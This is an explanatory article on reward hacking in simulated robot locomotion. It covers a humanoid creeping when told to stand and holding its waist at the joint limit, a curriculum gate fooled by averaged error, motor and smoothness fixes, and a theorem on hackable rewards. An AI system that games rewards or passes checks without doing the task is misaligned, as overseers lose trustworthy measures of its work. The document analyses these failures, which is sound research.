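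Halting is a failure to learn rather than an exploit if a skilled robot would earn more by crossing the obstacle. A common remedy is an extra reward for reaching a position beyond the obstacle, but the *Light-Loco-Parkour* robot could not track its own position. The deepsense.ai team's fall penalty in 2017 had also made its skeleton slower and more cautious, though the skeleton kept moving.

Fall penalties may also affect how a robot walks when it does move. In a webinar for a robotics company called Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, showed a video of a humanoid doing parkour. He considered it impressive but pointed out that the robot kept taking small stutter steps to reorient itself. He called this "Drunken Robot Syndrome" and suggested that it happens because the largest penalty in training is usually the one for falling over, so the robot learns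 to put staying upright above everything else.

Morgenstein, a practitioner, was explaining someone else's robot. He offered the explanation tentatively, as his own view and not the company's, and gave no measurements. He also acknowledged that rapid steps can be a sensible way to keep balance. He contrasted the video with the much smoother movement of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, but Atlas had learned from recorded human motion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fall penalty. A better test would be to train the same robot with several sizes of fall penalty and measure its step length and how often it falls.

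## A humanoid trained in Isaac Lab that passed its own checks

Morgenstein was interpreting someone else's video, whereas Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, could compare a simulated humanoid's training logs with what the robot did. At several points the logs looked good while the behaviour was wrong, either because the policy had found a way to earn more reward or because the test gave a false result.

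The humanoid is 1.91 metres tall, weighs 69 kilograms and exists only in simulation. Its policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg plus the waist, 50 times a second, while the arms and neck follow separate commands. Bora, who worked alone, simulated 2,048 copies at once on a laptop. Training took about 14 hours, or roughly 154 days of simulated time. It had four stages, and each stage after the first started from the previous stage's policy.

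This case is one robot, not a public benchmark, and its one line of training used a single random seed, so a second run might not show the same behaviour. But most of the components are standard. Bora used Isaac Lab, Nvidia's framework for training robots in GPU-parallel simulation, with a learning library called RSL-RL. Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* uses the same pair to train the Unitree H1. Bora's reward for following a speed command has the same form as the one in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* and in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a library of robot tasks for the MuJoCo engine. The width of the reward curve also matches Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a copy of Isaac Lab's standard H1 reward, and the default in LeggedGym-Ex, so calculations about that curve apply to those tasks whether or not their robots behave like Bora's.

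### Creeping forward when told to stand

Whenever the commanded speed was zero, the robot crept forward. The reward for following the command has the same form as in the ANYmal task:

reward = exp(−(c − v)² / σ²)

where c is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and σ, which sets the width of the curve, is 0.5 metres per second. If c is zero and the robot drifts at 0.2 metres per second, the exponent is −0.04 / 0.25, or −0.16. The robot still earns exp(−0.16), which is 0.85 of the full reward.

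Slower drift loses almost no reward, because the curve is flat at its peak. For small speeds the loss is close to v²/σ², so a robot that drifts half as fast loses only a quarter as much. Suppose that drifting also adds b points per metre per second. Bora suggests, for instance, that stepping slightly forward may make balancing easier than standing still. The gain, b × v, shrinks in proportion to speed, while the loss shrinks with the square of speed, so the gain is larger at low enough speeds. The speed with the highest total reward is therefore above zero, however small b is.

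The drift speed that maximises reward still depends on b. It is only about 1 centimetre per second if b is 0.1 and about 6 if b is 0.5. For it to be 0.2 metres per second, b would have to be about 1.4, a strong incentive when the reward for perfect tracking is 1. Bora doesn't report how fast the robot originally crept, so it is unclear whether a slight advantage was enough to make it creep.

Bora's patch is an extra cost of 1.5 × |v| that applies only when the command is zero. An absolute value has the same slope all the way down to zero, so a small drift no longer pays unless b is above 1.5. The difference is largest at low speeds (assuming that the tracking term has a weight of 1):

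| Drift (m/s) | Loss from the tracking curve | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.300 |

With the added penalty, the humanoid's measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. This is much slower than walking, but it still moves the robot 20 to 80 centimetres over a 20-second episode.

If Bora's explanation is right, the creeping was a small exploit, since the robot got more reward by disobeying the command to stand. But the simulator can also cause drift. *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, a post by MrOCW on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a Unitree G1 trained in Isaac Lab only to balance, which appeared to slide across a flat floor until it lost its balance. Changing the physics settings reduced a related jumping problem but crashed Isaac Lab, so MrOCW could not find out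 whether the change would stop the sliding. The success of Bora's patch doesn't rule out the simulator as a cause, because a policy that loses reward for drifting may also learn to correct for drift that the simulator causes.

Other designers have added similar penalties. *SSR* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, penalises each joint's absolute distance from its default angle when the command is close to zero, and Isaac Lab supplies a function that does the same. These terms keep the robot in its standing pose, whereas Bora's penalises its speed directly. MuJoCo Playground also lists a stand-still penalty, but the printed formula depends only on the commanded speed, which the robot cannot change. The code presumably includes the robot's movement.

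Another option is to narrow the curve. A reward file in *AURA* (2025) replaces the usual divisor of 0.25 in the exponent with 0.09 for speed and 0.1 for turning. According to a comment in the file, the tighter turning setting prevents shuffling. If the formula otherwise has the same form, drifting at 0.2 metres per second would earn 0.64 instead of 0.85. But the narrower curve is still flat at its peak, so it would lower the drift speed that earns the most reward without bringing it to zero.

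The flat peak also means that a robot loses little reward by ignoring slow commands. A robot told to walk at 0.1 metres per second earns 96% of the tracking reward by standing still. This may partly explain a problem noted in *REFINE-DP* (2026), where slow speed commands could make a humanoid step in place or overshoot. When the researchers instead commanded where the robot should place each foot, it reached its targets more accurately over ten trials.

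A flat reward curve can't explain every robot that stands still. In *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained another humanoid with Isaac Lab's example rewards. It kept its balance but stood still when told to walk at 0.625 metres per second. With the standard curve, standing still would earn only 0.21, and even a slow step forward would raise the reward. This looks more like a failure to learn, as with the robots that stopped in front of stepping stones in *Light-Loco-Parkour*. *Light-Loco-Parkour* fixed that with a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command, so the robot could slow down at an obstacle without losing the bonus. Li, Jiang and colleagues added three rewards for a regular gait, and their robot then walked at the commanded speed. However, they were comparing the example rewards with their own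 method, and the robot might also have walked with the example rewards alone if the training had been longer or better tuned.

### A waist held at its limit

Bora's original reward configuration, which came from a robot that turns by rotating its hips, penalised turning the waist. Bora's robot has no such hip joint, so Bora removed the penalty for training on rough terrain. The policy then held the waist at its 45-degree limit on every step.

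The logs showed no problem with the twisted policy, which looked better than the corrected one. It had a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of cases, while the corrected policy had a reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The two rewards are not strictly comparable, because the corrected policy's total included a term for the waist. Twisting may have helped the robot balance, but with only one run of each policy, the difference in falls may also be chance.

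If the reward has no term for the waist angle, even a weak side effect of that angle on the rest of the reward determines where the waist settles. Suppose each extra radian of twist adds 0.1 points by slightly improving stability. The reward then rises with twist all the way to the joint's mechanical stop. Bora considers a penalty of μ × q², where q is the angle from centre in radians. At the 45-degree limit, or 0.785 radians, the penalty's slope is 1.57μ, so the waist moves away from the limit once μ is above about 0.064.

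It does not necessarily move far. The reward is highest where the two slopes cancel, at q = 0.1 / (2μ), which is 29 degrees if μ is 0.1. A squared penalty is flat at its centre, like the speed reward at its peak, so even a weak incentive can shift the joint. The standard H1 reward avoids this by subtracting 0.1 times the absolute angle of the torso joint, which would keep the torso centred against any incentive weaker than 0.1 points per radian.

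Bora's final fix was to reward the robot for turning its waist to a target angle. The target is up to 40 degrees in either direction and is set to zero half the time. When told to turn 34 degrees, the robot held its waist between 28 and 36. At 28 degrees it still earns about 76% of the full waist reward, so the new term also tolerates some error.

Two other teams have seen policies drive joints to their limits. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *HiLo*, trained a humanoid called GR1 in Isaac Gym to imitate a recorded walk. It tended to push its joints to their maximum positions, which the researchers feared could damage a real robot. Ending the episode after a fall did not discourage this enough, so they also ended it if any joint passed 95% of its limit. Their reward did cover the joint angles, so the cause must differ from that of Bora's twisted waist. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a study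 of four-legged robots, found that earlier policies reached joint limits for a single time step, and added a large penalty in response. Neither team says how often it happened.

The usual penalty for joint limits might not have applied to the waist. Isaac Lab's version penalizes a joint only for going past a "soft" limit. In LeggedGym-Ex, the default soft limit is the same as the real one, so a joint can rest at its limit without penalty.

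### A leg that stayed on the ground

Later, Bora wanted the robot to stand on one leg and lift the other. A hand-written reference motion specified the angle of each joint over time, and the policy earned reward for following it. The curriculum began with a smaller version of the motion, and its gate enlarged the motion whenever the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

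The gate approved seven enlargements in a row, about as quickly as its rules allowed, even though the robot kept both feet on the floor throughout. Its lifting hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07.

Bora shows how averaging hides such a miss. If one joint out of n misses by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε, then

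average error ≤ ρ × e / n + ε

The robot had ten tracked joints, and the lift took up about 30% of the motion, so the hip's miss added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or 0.031 radians, to the average. To reach the threshold by itself, the hip would have had to miss by 0.25 × 10 / 0.3, or 8.3 radians. Even if the other errors averaged 0.04, it would have had to miss by 7 radians, which is still more than a full turn, so the hip could not physically have missed by enough to fail the gate.

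Requiring the robot not to fall made no difference, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall. The ANYmal gate at least doesn't pass a robot that stays where it is.

Bora argues that policies exploit gates as they exploit rewards, since the gate selects the policies that pass. That seems too strong here, because the gate did not choose between policies and the policy earned no reward for passing it. Its reward came from following the motion and not falling, and keeping both feet down was a reasonable way to earn some reward for each. The gate then passed the policy even though the leg had not moved.

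The reference motion was also at fault. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that matched the pose would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a lift. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres. When Bora then played the corrected motion through the motors, without any learned commands, the lifted foot stayed clear of the ground for the whole lift. Following the original motion could not have produced the lift the designer wanted, so this is a poor example of a policy avoiding a task it could have done.

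Bora proposes that the gate use the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, and that it require the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for part of the lift and reach a minimum height. Bora also found that such a requirement can be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lift, but in the reference motion at half size, the foot was in the air for only about 30%. Playing the motion through the motors first gives a threshold that at least one controller can meet.

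Bora also recommends recording how often a gate blocks advancement. If the gate passes the robot every time, its results don't show whether the robot has learned the skill. This doesn't prove there is a fault, since a robot that learns quickly could also pass every check, but it is a reason to look at the robot.

Resuming training from a checkpoint caused a separate problem. A checkpoint normally stores the policy but not the curriculum level, so the difficulty can drop. Bora's speed curriculum had reached 1.7 metres per second, but it restarted at 1.0 in the next stage and stayed there for 2,000 rounds of training. The terrain became easier too. The average speed-tracking score rose from 0.717 in the second stage to 0.758 in the third, but at least some of that gain probably came from the easier task. A fair comparison would require testing all the stages on the same terrain and commands.

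### False readings from noise and timing

During leg-lift training, the log showed the foot reaching 61 to 69% of its target height, but when Bora ran the same policy without exploration noise, the foot did not rise. Exploration noise is the random variation that a learning algorithm adds to its commands to try out new movements. Here it shifted the ankle targets by about 40 degrees, compared with about 6 at the hips, and tipped the foot onto its toe. This raised the foot's centre of mass, which the log recorded as height, although the foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight.

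Bora thinks training selected for this false reading, but the study doesn't show whether the noise grew because tipping the foot earned reward or was large for some other reason. The first would be an exploit, similar to that of the muscle-driven humanoid that used random signals to collect its entropy bonus. In either case the measurement was wrong, and more data would only have given a more precise estimate of the noise's effect. Bora's remedy is to test the policy without noise and count height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton.

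Bora's push test had a flaw that the policy did not cause. The test reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once. A 0.5 m/s push from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%.

The robots had started together and were walking in step, so each push hit all of them at the same point in their stride. A weak push can topple a robot that is about to shift its weight, while a stronger one at a better moment may not. Adding more robots doesn't help, because they are all at the same point too. Two policies with slightly different strides could also get very different results just because the pushes came at different points in the stride.

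Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window. Stronger pushes now caused more falls, and an apparent difference between left and right disappeared. The new results, for 32 robots and pushes from four directions, were:

| Robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking at 0.6 m/s | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
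| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

At every push strength, the robot fell more often when standing than when walking. This somewhat supports the idea that stepping helps it balance, and so Bora's explanation for the creeping, although walking at 0.6 metres per second is much faster than creeping.

The random window removes the timing bias completely only if it lasts a whole number of strides. If a stride took 0.8 seconds, for example, a one-second window would cover a quarter of the stride twice and the rest once. The remaining error shrinks as the window gets longer.

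The test also summarised its results incorrectly. It was meant to report the strongest push the robot could withstand from every direction, but it reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. The result showed no falls even though 38% of the robots had fallen when pushed from another side. Using the worst direction instead of the best fixes this without retraining.

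The push test also could not reveal a weakness to conditions it never varied. An earlier policy, trained with the robot's arms fixed, fell when one arm was held out to the side. It had overfitted to its training conditions, like the table-tennis player that could return only one kind of ball. Bora then moved the arms during training and added their positions to the policy's inputs.

### Dragging and scraping

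Designers of other robots often include reward terms to make the robots pick up their feet. *MuJoCo Playground* penalises feet that slip and rewards time in the air. *AgentWorld* (2025), a simulation platform for mobile robots, uses an air-time reward to encourage a humanoid to lift its feet rather than drag them. Menlo's *Reward Design*, documentation for a humanoid called Asimov, uses one to discourage shuffling. It adds that changing the reward was not enough to get the policy working on the real robot, and better models of the motors and timing mattered more. These terms suggest that designers worry about robots dragging their feet, but they don't show how often it happens without them.

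The standard H1 reward has both kinds of term, and its weights show roughly how strong they are. The figures below ignore the terms for posture and effort and are per step, before the program multiplies by the length of the time step. If the robot is told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, perfect walking earns 1 for speed, 1 for turning as commanded and up to 0.1 for air time, or about 2.1 in total. A robot that shuffled forward at full speed without lifting a foot would earn no air-time reward and lose 0.5 for sliding, leaving 1.5. A robot that stood still would earn about 1.02. The reward therefore favours walking, but a robot that has not learned to walk would still earn more by shuffling than by standing still.

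*Isaac Sim-to-Real* gives the clearest report of scraping. Earlier versions of its four-legged robot dragged their calves along the ground when moving backwards. The researchers added penalties for thigh and calf contact, which prevented the scraping and made the robot more stable. This fix requires a simulator that detects such contact. In the *MuJoCo Playground* tasks where a robot follows speed commands, only the feet can collide with anything, so a low calf would pass through the floor and the penalty would never apply.

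## Jerky motion and excess torque: a smoothness fix moved between simulators and robots

Many benchmarks leave out most of what limits a real motor. A real motor delivers less torque at high speed, heats up under load and wears out sooner if its commands keep reversing. In Walker2D, each hinge delivers exactly the torque the policy commands, immediately and at any joint speed. The simulated motor never heats up or wears out, and the policy can switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other 125 times a second.

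### Why full torque pays

Learned policies often use only the most extreme commands available, which engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Suppose each extra unit of torque at some instant adds k points to the robot's future reward. If the reward doesn't penalize torque, a command of a units adds k × a points. This is a straight line in a, so the best command is always at one end of the range.

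A squared cost bends the line, but often not by enough. With Walker2D's control cost, the command is worth

k × a − 0.001 × a²

which peaks at a = 500k. Since a cannot exceed 1, full torque is still the best choice whenever k is above 0.002 points. A walker that earns about 4 points per step will pass that mark easily.

Seyde and colleagues allowed policies only the two extreme commands at each joint. These policies generally did about as well on the DeepMind Control Suite as policies with the full range, across four learning algorithms. Several of the unrestricted policies also ended up using commands near the extremes. A high return on such tasks is therefore little evidence that a policy can control torque finely. A simulated body may still walk properly under on-off control, but such control would be hard to accept on a real robot.

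### Stronger motors, higher scores

*Learning locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, 2019) studied how motor strength affects learning. According to Reda and colleagues, the experiment multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6, and higher limits gave higher returns. When the limits were too low, the agent failed to walk. Excess torque therefore helps an agent discover how to walk as well as raising its score, which makes it awkward to remove. Abdolhosseini started with strong motors and tightened the limits during training, which made the motion more realistic without lowering performance. Reda and colleagues warn of unnatural movement at high limits but give no measurements.

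*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains with torque that the real motor cannot supply. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its power supply, so the torque available drops at high speed. The researchers trained policies for a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot with three models of this limit, then tested them all in a second simulator with realistic limits.

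| Motor model during training | Top speed in the test (m/s) | Pitching and rolling, relative to the refined model |
|---|---|---|
| Same maximum torque at every speed | 11.0 | 1.21 |
| Simplified drop in torque | 11.7 | 1.07 |
| Refined drop in torque | 12.4 | 1.00 |

The motor model that allowed the most torque in training produced the slowest robot, because the test did not allow the extra torque. Tao and colleagues explain that the policy exploited impossible torque in training, so the robot lost power and pitched back and forth when the test's limits cut the policy's commands short. They don't report how many training runs each figure is based on, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The refined model also worked on hardware, and the robot reached 11.65 metres per second outdoors.

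### PhySA and the 59.5% reduction

Another approach is to leave the simulated motors alone and reward smoother movement. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA* (short for Physical Smoothness and Aesthetics), tried this on MuJoCo's Humanoid-v5 with a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. Their reward for each step is

reward = task + 0.5 × appearance + physics + motion prior

The task part covers speed, staying up, height and motor effort. The motion prior favours poses similar to recorded human movement and is the same in every condition.

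For the appearance part, GPT-4o rates a 12-frame clip of the robot from 0 to 10 after every 200,000 training steps. The program blends each rating with the earlier ones, divides by 10 and subtracts 0.5. A blended rating of 6 adds 0.05 points to every step until the next rating, whatever the robot is doing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this term can't reward any particular posture. It only changes the reward for staying up, much like a survival bonus.

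The physics part adjusts the reward during training, much as an engineer might between runs. Every 2.5 million steps, the program checks whether stability, energy use or episode reward has got worse or stopped improving. It can then increase the penalty on commands at certain joints, remove a penalty that seems to be doing harm, or change nothing. In the two main runs, it changed the reward at three of eight checks.

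Fu and colleagues kept the two parts separate because vision-language models seemed to give jerky movement higher scores. When four such models rated about 100 clips each, jerkiness and score had an average correlation of 0.66. But the clips came from only two sets of trained policies, so some other difference between the two sets may explain the correlation. In a separate test, policies trained for upright posture and swinging arms had almost five times PhySA's joint acceleration and got nearly the same average rating, 5.01 compared with 4.92.

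The study's measure of roughness is joint acceleration. The program works out each joint's acceleration from its successive positions, combines the joints as

roughness = √(q̈₁² + q̈₂² + … + q̈ₙ²)

and averages the result over time. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had instead measured the commands, by splitting them into frequencies and giving fast oscillations more weight. The two can disagree. A heavy limb may hardly move while its command flips back and forth, and a hard footfall can jolt the joints even if the command is steady.

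In one long training run, PhySA's roughness was 171.4, which was 59.5% lower than the 423.8 for Prompt2Policy, a method with the same task reward. Mechanical power was also 43% lower, and episodes lasted 57% longer. But when Fu and colleagues trained both methods from scratch with three random seeds, the reduction in roughness was only 7.2%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The long run had continued from earlier checkpoints, which may also have contributed to its larger reduction.

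PhySA did better against three other methods after 2.6 million steps, again with three seeds. Its roughness was 26 to 32% lower, a statistically significant difference in each case. However, its humanoid lasted an average of only 74 steps, or about 1.1 seconds, while the others lasted 116 to 186. It fell too early to show much walking, so this is weak evidence of a smoother gait.

One of those other methods, Eureka, produced a clear exploit. Its humanoid stood on the spot moving its legs back and forth, and finished an episode within 3 millimetres of where it started. The reward that Eureka's language model wrote did not penalise staying in place, so the humanoid could just collect the survival bonus. All three training runs ended this way. The movement was also about 46% rougher than PhySA's.

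PhySA's humanoid became smoother without using less torque. When Fu and colleagues replayed the policies, joint speeds were 35% lower than with Prompt2Policy but torque was 6% higher. The humanoid moved a few joints and held the rest nearly still, and 92.8% of its commands were at their limit. A joint that pushes steadily against a load without moving adds nothing to roughness or to mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. A real motor would still heat up roughly in proportion to the square of the torque, so 6% more torque means about 12% more of this heat.

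### The same reward in Isaac and on the G1

Fu and colleagues next tested whether the gain would hold in a different simulator. They kept the humanoid and the task and changed only the physics engine, replacing MuJoCo with Isaac Lab. In another experiment, they changed both the simulator and the body, using the Unitree G1. The table gives PhySA's roughness relative to the baseline.

| Test | Training runs | Change in roughness |
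|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, long run | 1 | −59.5% |
| MuJoCo, trained from scratch | 3 | −7.2% |
| Isaac, original weights | 3 | −2.2% |
| Isaac, smoothness weight × 50 | 5 | −1.0% |
| Isaac, smoothness weight × 60 | 5 | −1.1% |
| G1, original survival bonus | 3 | +3.4% |
| G1, corrected bonus | 3 | −1.7% |

Apart from the long run, which has no spread to test against, none of these changes is statistically significant.

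Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is how each engine divides time. MuJoCo normally runs five small physics steps for each command, which evens out the spikes in force when a foot lands. When they retrained in MuJoCo with one coarse step of a sixtieth of a second, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. This shows that a smoothness penalty with a fixed weight can be negligible in one simulator and dominant in another. That mismatch doesn't explain the missing gain, though, because increasing the weight in Isaac did not restore it. A simpler explanation is that there was little gain to transfer. The three-seed result in MuJoCo was not significant either, and with so few runs, 7.2% and 2.2% are hard to tell apart.

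On the G1, the researchers tried 38 combinations of settings, and the best reduced roughness by 4.8%. That result has a p-value of 0.04 by itself, but about two of 38 tries would do that well by chance. The G1 experiment changed both the engine and the body, so it can't show which mattered. Fu and colleagues suggest running the G1 in MuJoCo to find out.

### A survival bonus the robot could not reach

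Fu and colleagues also made a mistake in the first G1 runs by copying the survival bonus from Humanoid-v5, where the robot earned it only if its torso was at least 1.1 metres above the ground. The G1's standing height is 0.793 metres, so it couldn't earn the bonus even by standing perfectly, and it lost 10 points at every step instead. It would therefore have lost fewer points by falling early than by standing, but Fu and colleagues don't report whether it learned to fall early.

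The correction sets the threshold at 76.9% of the robot's standing height, the ratio of the original 1.1-metre threshold to the original humanoid's height of 1.43 metres. For the G1, this is 0.610 metres. The share of steps that earned the bonus then rose from 0% to 94.1%, but the improvement in smoothness remained insignificant.

This was a porting mistake, not an exploit. The policy had not found an unintended way to score well, since even the intended behaviour scored badly. The mistake shows a risk in reusing patches. The height rule is a sensible guard against crawling or sliding, and its formula works for any upright robot, but the number in it is specific to one body. The right weight for a smoothness penalty likewise depends on the simulator's time step. Bora's humanoid had a similar problem with a waist penalty taken from a robot with different hips. A quick check before training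 is to put the new robot in its normal standing pose and calculate each reward term, which would have revealed the −10 on the G1.

### What penalties and motor models each cover

A smoothness penalty lowers an agent's reward for making rapid changes, even if the simulated motor allows them. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid policy trained without smoothness terms had more high-frequency energy in its commands than the base policy on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. However, an agent can also avoid such a penalty by doing very little.

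*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) measured this on Hopper, a one-legged Gymnasium task. Each policy update combines a change that should raise the return with one that makes successive commands more similar. When the two conflict, DAMPER removes the part of the smoothness change that would lower the return. The comparison below used five training runs per method and a frequency-based score for oscillation.

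| Method | Return | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothness term | 3,604 | 3.061 |
| DAMPER | 3,078 | 0.240 |
| Smoothness change added in full | 317 | 0.053 |

The smoothest policy, which would have ranked first on oscillation alone, had almost stopped doing the task. But smoother motion does not always lower return. On the four-legged Ant task, DAMPER reduced oscillation by 38% and average return was slightly higher than without it, although returns varied too much between runs to call that an improvement.

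Realistic motor models prevent a policy from depending on torque that the hardware can't deliver. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes building a simple one by measuring how each motor's torque falls with speed and setting torque and speed limits at the bend in the curve. For the humanoid's knee, the limits were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) found that policies trained without a motor model can fail on real robots even at low speeds.

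For some motors, a limit alone is not enough. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to throw a ball as far as possible. A policy trained in the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball at all on the real arm. The researchers then trained a small network to correct the simulated torques until the joints moved as they did in recordings of the real arm. With that correction, the real arm threw farther than with any of the five alternatives they tested. But the simulated arm still could not break. During development, violent movements broke two of the real arm's links and bent a third, so the researchers had to reinforce it.

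A motor model also doesn't prevent bad movement within the motor's limits. A policy can still switch between the highest and lowest torque available, and the model would rule out flailing policies like those on HumanoidBench only if they needed more torque than the motor can produce.

Heat is hard to cover with either method because it builds up slowly. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) tested a Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kilograms. The robot's training reward already penalized power use and uneven power across the joints, but a motor still overheated and the robot shut down after 19 minutes. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds but by about 20 degrees in the long run, so the difference hardly shows up in a short training episode.

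To fix this, they calculated the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way, and penalised the hottest ones. The new policy walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Each policy was tested once, but the new one was tested in a warmer room, so room temperature can't explain the improvement.

Ségas and colleagues also had to keep their own penalty from being gamed. In their model, the motors cool faster when the robot moves faster, so they gave it the commanded speed instead of the actual one. Otherwise a robot could presumably have lowered its predicted temperature by walking faster than commanded. They also chose not to penalise temperature differences between motors, because a robot could reduce them by heating the cooler motors.

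## What the cases share and how well the patches held

Penalising motor heat worked because researchers had seen a robot shut down and could identify the cause. Most patches to the newer locomotion tasks also began when somebody happened to notice a behaviour. The table lists the main cases, and its last column separates designed studies from behaviour that researchers measured in passing, reported without counts or recalled as an anecdote.

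| Behaviour | What it exploited | Upgrade in place | Patch | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping on the healthy leg | Reward | Muscles, commanded speed | New reward and a second leg the next year | Winner walked, next two teams side-stepped | Measured in passing |
| Legs passing through each other | Contact model | Muscles | Penalty for crossed feet | Team satisfied, effect on score unknown | Reported |
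| Knees locked backwards | Reward | Muscles | Penalty for joint pain | Closer to human walking, but not tested separately | Reported |
| Muscle signals far out of range | Actuation | Muscles | Penalty or changed objective | Both improved walking | Designed study |
| Hopping backwards, rocking in place | Reward | Real robot model, success threshold | None tested | – | Scripted test |
| Diving at a box | Termination rule | Real robot model | Extra terms for stability | Higher official score, realistic posture | Reported |
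| Rolling up stairs | Reward | Rule against body contact | Controller trained on human motion | Walked, for a lower return | Three runs, 46 raters |
| Sliding on the hips | Termination rule, removed on purpose | GPU-parallel simulation | Minimum torso height | Had prevented the slide | Anecdote |
| Creeping when told to stand | Reward | GPU-parallel simulation, commanded speed | Cost on any movement | Drift of 1 to 4 cm/s | Measured, one run |
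| Waist held at its limit | Reward | GPU-parallel simulation | Target angle for the waist | Within 6 degrees of a 34-degree target | Measured, one run |
| Both feet down in a leg lift | Curriculum gate | Harder levels earned by passing | Test of the worst joint and the foot's load | Not reported | Measured, one run |
| Tilted foot logged as lifted | Measurement | GPU-parallel simulation | Test without exploration noise | Exposed the false reading | Measured, one run |
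| Torque no real motor could supply | Actuation | Real robot model | Better motor model | Top speed in a stricter test rose from 11.0 to 12.4 m/s | Designed study, runs not stated |

The reward accounts for six of the thirteen rows, and no other part of a benchmark accounts for more than two. The count is rough because four rows (the creeping, the waist, the leg lift and the tilted foot) come from Bora's single line of training, and two others (the gate and the height log) may have been faulty tests rather than exploits.

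Where researchers measured the outcome, the unwanted behaviour mostly shrank or went away. But only the fix for the muscle signals was tested in as many as 15 runs per set-up, and few of the published accounts describe looking for new problems in the patched policy. New problems sometimes appeared anyway. Side-stepping followed the prosthetics contest's new reward, and knees locked under an effort penalty.

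No row shows a policy on a newer task gaining score from a proven error in the contact calculations. The skeleton with crossing legs may have gained nothing by it, and no one has confirmed why the Unitree G1 seemed to slide across a flat floor in Isaac Lab. Clearer bugs come from elsewhere, such as the HalfCheetah cartwheel. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes another, in which agents for the Atari game Riverraid exploited a fault in the game by stopping their plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, collecting reward for surviving without shooting. Contact bugs may be rare in the newer suites, or researchers may be missing them. Proving one usually takes a second simulator or a finer time step, and many of these studies scored a policy only in the simulator where it was trained.

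### What better physics removes

A simulator determines which movements are possible, and a reward ranks them. More realistic physics rules out some movements but doesn't change how the reward ranks the rest, so it removes an exploit only if that exploit depended on something no real body could do.

Excess torque is the best example. Once the training simulator modeled the motor's loss of torque at high speed, the policy could no longer rely on torque it would not have in the test. Simulating collisions between the legs would likewise stop one leg from passing through the other.

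Rolling up a staircase, hopping backwards, rocking in place and holding the waist at its stop break no physical law, and a real robot could probably do some version of each. A more faithful model of the H1 robot would still earn reward for travelling backwards at 1 metre per second. Better modelling might even favour an exploit. If it makes balancing harder, it may reduce the reward for walking up stairs more than the reward for tumbling up them.

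The locked knee falls somewhere in between. In a person, resting on a knee that bends the wrong way hurts and eventually does damage. A simulator with ligaments that tear could have made the trick fail without a change to the reward, provided the damage weakened the leg before the episode ended. The researchers instead changed the reward to penalize the load on the knee.

### How rare a safe stand-in is

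Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is safe to optimise one reward in place of another. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J for a policy's expected return, the pair is hackable if some policies A and B satisfy

J_intended(A) < J_intended(B) and J_official(A) > J_official(B)

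If there is no such pair of policies, improving the official return can never lower the intended one.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means it includes all small variations on some policy. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set, then either one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all the policies identically. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best official return, so the theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded.

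A policy's return adds up the reward for each situation and command, multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so the return is linear in those visit frequencies. Two linear scores over a continuous region must disagree somewhere unless their contour lines coincide or one of them is flat.

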